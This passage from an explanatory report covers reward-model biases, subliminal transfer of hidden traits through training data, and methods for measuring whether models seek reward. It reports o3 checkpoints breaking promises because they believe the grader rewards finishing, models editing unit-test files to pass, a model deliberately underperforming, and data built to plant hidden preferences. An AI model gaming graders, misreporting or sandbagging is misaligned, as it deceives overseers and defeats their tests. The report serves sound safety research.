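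New labels also can't correct an error that raters keep making. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may drift towards the same preferences, for instance for strong emotional validation. They propose tests of this hypothesis but have no data yet. If they are right, each round of labels would train the reward model on the shifted preferences, and agreement between raters, the usual check on label quality, would not reveal the problem.

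## Finding hidden patterns in a grader and tracing them into the model

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share, so a developer has to find it before correcting it. Many of these preferences are well known, and a developer can test for them specifically. Others are discovered only when a trained model starts behaving oddly. Some can reach the model through data in which no reader would notice them.

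### Known biases in recent reward models

The usual test for a known bias is to change only one feature of an answer and compare the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, four recent and highly ranked and one older.

To test for length bias, researchers gave each reward model a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school mathematics problem, both about 180 words long. They then padded the correct answer to about 480 words. The older model did no better than chance at the original length, but picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the old preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A developer who tests only for a preference for long answers would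 miss this bias against them.

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without help, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, and one of the recent models did so 58% of the time. Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

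The reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between the reward and how typical a text was of a given language model averaged only about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Goel and colleagues' AI judges similarly favoured models that made mistakes like their own. Style can also hide a reward model's lack of judgement. *SteerRM* (2026) cites the RM-Bench benchmark, on which many reward models scored close to chance in the hardest setting, which controls for style.

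Some of these biases are fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated padded answers from concise ones, and subtracted it. This method worked for biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers. It failed for the bias towards agreement with the user, because any change that made a reward model less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made it less likely to accept right ones, or had some other drawback.

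They used these reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. Subtracting the length direction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04, and for four of the five reward models the chosen answers did better on a length-adjusted quality measure. Length had therefore been affecting which answers the reward models chose. They did not train policies on the reward models, so their results don't show that a policy would learn the biases. There is better evidence that training also passes on a grader's bias, from a case in which nobody had planned to test for one.

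### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit that traced a model's odd behaviour back to a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

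The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

This did not yet show that training was the cause, because the model might have mentioned goblins simply by following its system prompt (standing instructions that it receives before the user's message). The Nerdy personality's system prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world.

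OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It tended to score the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Even a small advantage can have a large effect under a weak KL penalty, as with the joking answers.

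The Nerdy reward couldn't directly explain why goblins appeared in other responses, because OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. So OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they had tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand responses with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.3. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the rewarded condition to the rest of the model's behaviour.

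Later training could then reinforce a tic that one reward has made common. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for further training, so the tic can enter the next model's data. When OpenAI searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

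OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The evidence is good but circumstantial, since OpenAI does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward. The comparison of outputs also does not show exactly what the reward favoured. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those. The search of GPT-5.5's data shows how the tic could have entered the new model, but not how much of the increase came from that data.

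### Repeating the audit for other habits

A developer can check the same three things for any habit that can be counted: how the grader scores it, where it spreads and whether it has entered later training data.

Scoring pairs of outputs for the same task removes differences in difficulty, but the two answers may still differ in other ways. To control for those, the developer can change one phrase in an answer and score it again. If replacing "goblin" with "small fault" changes the score while the rest of the answer stays the same, the change is due to that phrase. The developer should also compare the original outputs, because they show what training rewarded. It also helps to check each reward separately, since a total score could have hidden the preference in the Nerdy reward.

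Tracking the habit outside the rewarded condition takes many samples, because it may be rare there. Use of "goblin" rose by 175%, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If the word appeared in 0.1% of responses before training and 0.275% after, the developer would need about 4,900 responses from each model for the difference to be twice its standard error. Small absolute changes can also be easy to dismiss. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand looks negligible next to a rise from 10 to 30, but both are triplings, and the smaller one may be the first sign that a habit has spread.

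When searching later training data, the developer should look for related forms of the habit as well as the original word, and read some of the matches before filtering any out. Filtering out mentions of frogs would have removed mostly legitimate text.

All of this requires someone to notice the habit first, and automated searches can suggest candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference pairs in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, for features that predicted which answer was preferred. Without being told what to look for, it recovered several known biases. Length and formatting dominated one subset, markdown headings mattered in factual questions, and an instructional opening predicted the verdict in mathematics. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared. This pattern may be reasonable, because refusing is often the right response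 to a dangerous request. A person still has to decide which of the patterns found by such a search are errors.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) started from a reward model's scores instead. It generated possible explanations for 50 of the model's verdicts, filtered them with counterfactual tests and grouped those that remained into six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data based on these suspected biases made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues.

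### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Counting goblins works because the word appears in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student model picks up its supervisor's preference from data that never mention it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They use a system prompt to tell a model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, this student says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

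Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found it in models that handle images. Animal and facial preferences passed through numbers from an unrelated visual task, although the strength varied with the preference and the model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it, if student and supervisor start from the same weights, one small enough step of training on any of the supervisor's outputs moves the student's weights towards the supervisor's. The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Let the supervisor's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and let *J* be the matrix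 that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The supervisor's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ. A training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the supervisor, whatever the input was about. If the change that gave the supervisor its preference for cats also slightly altered the numbers it generates, then learning to match those numbers partly reproduces that change. But the theorem covers a small step in weights, and doesn't guarantee that the preference will appear in the student's outputs.

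In practice it often doesn't. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given that prompt, but in only 12.9% when given no system prompt.

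A failure to transfer doesn't mean that the data are clean, even though these results make subliminal learning look fragile. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied two Llama models that showed very little subliminal learning under the standard recipe. When they added 16 tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into internal vectors, the same kind of data changed these models' preferences too.

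### A judge's trait in preference labels

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge can leave traces in training data by only picking the better of two answers. Such a judge supplies a single bit for each pair, whereas a supervisor that writes the data has many opportunities to leave traces.

Magistrali and colleagues used copies of Qwen2.5-7B as both student and judge. The student, which had no special prompt, wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. The judge then calculated how probable each continuation was under two system prompts, a neutral one and one telling the judge that it loved cats. The continuation whose probability rose most under the cat prompt became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the student on these pairs with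 direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and then asked it to pick its favourite from a list of five animals.

They included two controls. One student trained on pairs chosen without any mention of an animal. Another trained on the cat judge's pairs with the labels swapped, so it saw exactly the same text and only the direction of the preference changed. If the labels carry the trait, normal labels should increase the preference for cats and swapped labels should reduce it. The table gives the share of test questions on which each student favoured the judge's animal more than the control did, and the total gap between the two students on the study's preference score:

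| Judge's animal | Normal labels beat control | Swapped labels beat control | Gap between the two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 13.3 |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 13.2 |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 1.4 |

The labels carried a clear preference for cats and lions, but hardly any for pandas. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had much smaller effects, with gaps of 1.2 to 2.3. Magistrali and colleagues also ran a second round, in which the trained students wrote new lists for the judge. The effect grew under ordinary fine-tuning but shrank under DPO.

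This judge was also unusual, because comparing two sets of probabilities removes nearly everything that would normally affect its judgement and leaves only the effect of the cat prompt. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the prompted judge to choose between two lists in words, as most AI judges do, the result reversed. The student with normal labels favoured the judge's animal more than the student with swapped labels did on only 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge whose preference came from fine-tuning, the result was in the expected direction for lions (84%) and, by a small margin, for pandas (62%), but still reversed for cats (2%).

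### A judge's trait in scores on the student's own outputs

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) moved the test closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The student writes eight lists for each prompt, made up of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge is the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal. It scores each list by the log-probability it assigns to that list, and no neutral judge's score is subtracted. Training then standardises the eight scores, as in RLVR.

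Most of what such a student learns has nothing to do with animals. To isolate the trait, Kim and Choi trained each student twice from the same starting weights, for example once with a judge that preferred sloths and once with a judge that preferred lemurs, and compared the results. They repeated this for six pairs of animals, two small models, two kinds of list and two ways of giving the judge its preference, for a total of 48 settings. They excluded two settings because the student broke the format rules too often. The others each had between 8 and 28 pairs of training runs.

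Transfer was clear in 17 settings, all in the judge's direction, and narrowly missed the usual threshold in one more. The effects were small. In those 18 settings, the relative probability of the two animal names differed by 2% to 18% between the paired students. How often students named each animal when asked changed in only two settings, by less than two percentage points, and neither change was significant after correction for the number of settings tested.

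Kim and Choi confirmed the cause in a further experiment. They split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them, then trained on the average alone. Transfer disappeared in both settings they tried, although the student's behaviour changed as much overall as before.

They also worked out what carried the preference. With invented words, the judge favoured strings that shared letters with its animal's name. With numbers, the judge leaned slightly towards larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's size. Much of this leaning remained when the judge was told that it *hated* the animal, so the animal's name itself had shifted the scores, and the judge's attitude mattered less than one would expect.

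The same thing can happen with traits that matter more. When the judge's trait was a love of being harsh, rude or persuasive, six of twelve settings showed clear transfer at the end of training, though in two of those the student moved away from the judge's trait. How often the student chose one description of itself over another never shifted by more than one percentage point.

The models are small, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the judge measures how probable a list is rather than how good it is. Its scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the student's own probabilities. A judge that marks essays against written criteria would give quite different scores, and nobody has shown that a hidden trait passes through such scores as easily.

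### A steering-vector explanation

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the original effect, in which the student trains on the supervisor's text. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that experimenters add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Blank and colleagues measured the average change in activity that the prompt about cats causes, and treated it as the supervisor's steering vector. The average change that fine-tuning caused in the student's activity pointed in a similar direction, and the two became more similar as training went on.

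They tested both vectors by adding and removing them. When they removed the supervisor's vector while it wrote its numbers, with the prompt still in place, the numbers lost nearly all their effect. When they added the vector without any prompt, the resulting numbers passed on the preference. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model produced the preference, and cancelling that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains a large part of it but not all.

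This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the model had no effect on its stated preference, and students didn't learn those preferences from the numbers either. Across all 16, preferences for animals with more effective vectors tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.75.

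They agree with Nief and colleagues that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained. The effect also required an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, although they mention other work where a simpler optimiser was enough. They did not test students that learn from a judge's labels or scores, so the mechanism there may differ.

### Must the grader and the model share a base?

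With meaningless data, sharing a base model seems to matter a great deal. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector from one model helped to predict that model's own numbers but was much less reliable on another's. Kim and Choi replaced their judges with ones built on a different model family or on larger models, and detected no transfer in any setting. The new judges did have animal-related leanings in their scores, but these fell on different lists. Their pattern of preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with that of the student's own judge. (The effects were already small with a shared base, so even weaker ones could have gone undetected.)

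With ordinary text, by contrast, Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection, in which a model picks existing preference pairs that fit a hidden instruction. They measured how strongly the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, first without a system prompt and then with one, such as a prompt telling the model to be extremely sycophantic. They kept the pairs for which the prompt increased this preference most. The answers and labels stay unchanged, and the selected pairs appear unrelated to the prompt.

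Hu and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in this way, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on them. The students became more sycophantic than they did when trained on randomly selected pairs, and a second set, selected with a prompt about an evil AI, made them more misaligned. The effects probably appeared in unrelated models because real answers differ in tone and attitude in ways that many models represent similarly, whereas a leaning towards larger numbers is peculiar to one model.

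A developer can therefore reduce one risk by choosing a judge from a different model family, but this gives little protection against a bias in how the judge selects ordinary text. It may also make RLHF less effective. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF went better when the reward model and the policy shared a base model.

### How small a biased share can be

Selecting 25,000 pairs for the same hidden trait makes every pair push in one direction, but in practice a pattern may affect only a small part of the data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how small that part can be. They mixed ordinary human preference data with pairs in which only the preferred answer contained the word "AI". These pairs made up 0%, 3% or 5% of the mixture. The researchers trained a reward model on each mixture and used it to choose the best of several answers.

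At 5%, the chosen answers contained "AI" more often as the number of candidates grew, and the increase was comparable to that from a dataset built entirely from the biased model's answers. A reviewer who read 50 pairs at random would expect to see only two or three from that 5%.

The experiment covers only one keyword and three mixtures, and the policy's weights did not change, so the result does not establish 5% as a general threshold. The share needed might be larger for a subtler pattern and smaller for a simpler or more consistent one. A reward model is also less likely to learn that "AI" is good if the other 95%, the ordinary data, contains many rejected answers with that word.

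### What an audit can and cannot find

When a pattern leaves no visible trace, reading the data won't reveal it, but a model can sometimes help to recover it. Hu and colleagues start from the fact that a system prompt produced the data. If *s*\* is that prompt, the expected loss of the original model under any other prompt *s* is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

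The KL divergence is zero when *s* equals *s*\*, so the prompt that best predicts the data is the one that generated them. Searching every possible prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, first finds a sequence of vectors that works as a prompt. It then asks the model to put that sequence into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from supervisors that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven methods that did not ask the model to describe the vectors failed in every run. SALVE also worked on data that had no effect on the student, so it can detect a trait before a change in the training recipe causes the student to pick it up. For almost every model, at least one of three runs on the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment gave a revealing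 description, while runs on random pairs almost always gave generic ones.

The descriptions can include invented content, such as an unrelated warning about carbohydrates in a sycophantic prompt. Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE mainly on data that they knew contained a single planted trait. A short prompt can express only the most prominent effects of a dataset, so it could leave out a weak preference when a stronger one is present.

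Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They use one supervisor to generate data for several tasks. They then fine-tune the same base model separately on each task's data and compare the changes in weights. A hidden trait should contribute about equally to every change, while useful skills vary from task to task. Their method, STIFLE, divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies across tasks.

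Suppose the changes have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 in the trait's direction, and an average of 5 and a variance of 4 in the direction of some skill. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and only 5/4 = 1.25 for the skill, so the result points mostly towards the trait. The developer can then exaggerate this direction until the model starts to mention the trait in unrelated conversations, and subtract it once the trait is clear. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on seven new tasks, this revealed the planted animal preferences, and removing them barely affected the model's performance on the tasks.

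STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. It can miss a trait that only some of the tasks pass on, and it can confuse a trait with a skill if the tasks that need more of the skill also pass on more of the trait. It also assumes the developer can get several varied datasets from the same supervisor.

Kim and Choi propose a check that developers can run before training. The developer has the judge score a sample of the student's outputs twice, once with a trait and once with its opposite, and calculates how much reinforcing each output would push the student towards the trait. The trait is more likely to transfer if the outputs it makes the judge favour are also the ones that push the student towards it. In 35 of the animal settings, the strength of this match had a correlation of about 0.49 with the eventual transfer. In the twelve settings for harshness, rudeness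 and persuasiveness, the three with the weakest match showed no transfer, and the other nine all started to move in the predicted direction, although two later reversed. The check requires access to the student's weights and the judge's probabilities, and the developer has to name the trait in advance.

A clean result from any of these methods therefore covers only the traits, data and conditions that the developer tested. A student's preference may appear under one system prompt but not another, as it did in the wolf experiment. A developer who compares a trained model only with its predecessor can also miss a habit that both picked up from the same grader, because the comparison shows only what changed.

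## Testing whether the model acts on beliefs about its grader

Finding a grader's preference in a trained model doesn't explain why the model acts on it. For example, a model may mention goblins because training made the word more frequent, or because it expects whoever scores the answer to like goblins. The answers look the same either way, but only a model that was trying to please the grader would stop mentioning goblins if it came to believe that the grader disliked them.

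*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree. Its definition of a grader also covers the programs that score a finished model's tests and the monitors that watch the model in use. Reward-seeking affects which of a grader's errors a model can pick up. Habits come from behaviour that training has reinforced, but a reward-seeker can act on any error it believes the grader makes, even one it has only read about or one the grader doesn't make.

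### Why outputs and stated reasoning are weak evidence

If the unit tests are good, a model that tries to write working programs and one that tries to pass the tests both earn full reward. Neither their outputs nor more training of the same kind can distinguish them, just as correct labels can't distinguish the human simulator from the honest reporter.

Cheating isn't a reliable sign of reward-seeking either. Developers speak of reward hacking when a model earns a high reward through actions that its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model can do either without the other:

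| | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | Hardcodes the results that the unit tests expect, because it thinks this will score well | Considers hardcoding them, expects a grader to notice and solves the task properly |
| Doesn't reason about reward | Drives a boat in circles in a racing game to collect points | Solves the task without thinking about its score |

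A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to notice cheating is hard to detect, since its developers see only a proper solution. It might hardcode the results next time if it decided that nobody would check.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning sometimes explicitly mentions a grader. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late training checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

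Reasoning about the grader is useful evidence when it appears, but its absence proves little. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model can also reason about its grader at length and then ignore the grader when it acts.

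Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may recognise the test. When a grader's preference conflicted with the user's in one prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. It may have cared more about the user, or expected its testers to reward loyalty to users.

### Changing what the model believes

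Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead change the model's beliefs through further training, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages, internal memos and other documents set in a world where some claim is true, and the model under study trains on them as it would on ordinary pretraining text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, because the model could simply imitate any response they described.

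Most of the claims concern Python style. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension, put text in single or double quotes, and write code that recovers from errors or stops at them. Neither option in each pair is correct in general, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

At first, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about one authority at a time, and the measurement failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents in which EU law favoured list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that tries to help users might learn that graders reward comprehensions, infer that users like them too and write more of them.

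The contrastive version of the method therefore always sets the grader against another authority. That authority is the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that a model has little reason to care about, an invented EU regulation. Højmark and colleagues finetune two copies of the same model. For one copy, the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* and the other authority *D* prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. For the other copy, they swap the preferences. Each copy trains on about 4,600 documents for each authority. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the resulting difference the grader gap:

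$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *R* is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature. Suppose one copy believes that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and it writes comprehensions in 70% of its programs. The other copy believes the reverse and writes them in 30%, so the grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed users to the same extent would have a gap of −40. If reading about comprehensions makes a model use them more, both rates rise and the effect largely cancels out.

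Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, so Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two rates in the first formula. In the example, this is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 1.69. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds.

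The gap measures only how much more the grader influences the model than the other authority does. Suppose each one's preference shifts the log-odds towards what it likes, by *a* for the grader and *b* for the other authority. The log-odds are then *a* − *b* above the baseline in one copy and *a* − *b* below it in the other, so the gap is 2(*a* − *b*). The gap is zero whether the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight.

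### Models with known dispositions

To check that the method detects what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority that the version had been trained to please. For list comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

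On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when users and the grader conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to that version's training than to the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had instilled the user-pleasing disposition least firmly. This version still favoured users more than the original model did. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at ranking the authorities it follows.

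A harder test used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with verifiable rewards on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit-test files instead of solving the problems. The documents used to measure the gap never mentioned editing test files. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

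These results are good evidence that the gap tracks something real, since learning only to edit test files wouldn't explain why a model changes its list comprehensions. But as *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, acknowledges, each such model gives only about one bit of information, namely whether the gap pointed or moved in the expected direction. The tests don't establish that a gap of 40 points means twice as much reward-seeking as a gap of 20.

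### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. None of the checkpoints had received safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

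The grader gap, averaged over the tasks, trended upwards from the earliest to the latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed small and changed much less. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have merely become better at following whatever the documents described, because that should have widened the other gaps too.

A rising gap could also mean that the other authority lost influence (*b* fell) while the grader's influence stayed the same. The comparison with EU law makes this less likely. The regulation was invented, so it should have had little influence on the model from the start. This means *b* could not fall much, yet the grader gap still grew.

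The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller and less certain on two other sets that Højmark and colleagues examined closely, one of realistic programming exercises and one that combined coding with moral dilemmas. Models may seek reward less on such tasks, or may fail to recall the documents while working on them. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer, but concluded that neither explained the trend adequately.

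A preference for single quotes harms nobody, so the team also tested honesty. In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then finds that it can't finish its work without the tool. One copy of each checkpoint trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were the other way round. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise:

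| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. After reasoning that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, it made the promise and broke it. In a second scenario, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap between the copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

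The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given the documents, so they did not make it more dishonest. The documents in which the grader rewards honesty brought the rate down to 9%. The late checkpoint may therefore have assumed all along that its grader rewarded only finished tasks. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general.

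The low rate of 9% is in some ways more worrying than the high one, because a developer who saw only the copy with the low rate would conclude that it was honest, even though its honesty depended on what it believed about its grader. Any safety test that the model recognised as a test would be less reliable for the same reason.

### An attempt that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, so outsiders can run the comparison that Højmark and colleagues ran inside OpenAI. vigji did the project during a training course and released the code, documents and outputs, so it is much easier to check than the o3 experiment.

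The attempt is still only weak evidence against the method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the measurement worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it. According to the follow-up, a model with too little finetuning can answer questions about the grader's preferences but doesn't recall them while coding, and one with too much prints passages of documents during its tests. vigji also released adapters, which are small trained additions to a model, whereas Højmark and colleagues finetuned all of o3's weights. But they also used adapters successfully on gpt-oss-120b, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

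A positive control would help to interpret the null result. Researchers could train a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader, apply the same documents and see whether the gap appeared. If it did, the original null result would be evidence that ordinary training had not made Olmo a reward-seeker. If it didn't, the documents or the finetuning would need more work.

The models' training may also explain the difference. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often Olmo models mention that somebody may be testing them. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, became more common when the model learned from example answers, collapsed during training on preference pairs and rose again with verifiable rewards. Three more weeks of this last stage roughly doubled their frequency in a 32-billion-parameter model. Training with verifiable rewards was therefore strong enough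 to change how often Olmo mentioned tests, but a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever scores it. The earlier preference training may also have given Olmo 3 a stronger inclination to serve users than the o3 checkpoints had.

Model families also differ in how readily they generalise from one exploit to others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In finetuning experiments, gpt-oss models generalised cheating much more readily than Qwen 3 models. Kimi K2.5's small gaps fit this pattern. However, it is too early to conclude that Olmo is immune. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked its reward during reinforcement learning and became one of the most misaligned models in the experiments. That model had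 first trained on synthetic documents, and its training tasks were exploitable. If Olmo 3's ordinary training rarely rewarded unintended behaviour, it would also have created less pressure towards reward-seeking.

The positive result is limited because it comes from a single training run of a single model, on mostly short tasks. Finetuning also produces a new model, and Højmark and colleagues have not broadly compared its behaviour on unrelated prompts with the original's. The follow-up gives an example of finetuning producing an unintended belief. The team finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents in which developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a test, to see whether it would hold back. Instead it sometimes concluded that the unlearning had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well. Poorly matched documents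 can bias the size of a gap at every checkpoint but can't easily explain why the gap grows during training. Side effects of finetuning could explain the growth if later checkpoints are more prone to them.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about a grader after ordinary training. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model that behaves this way. They wanted a model with a known but concealed aim, to test whether investigators would discover it. They first taught the model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of them. They left other errors out of this second stage to use as a test.

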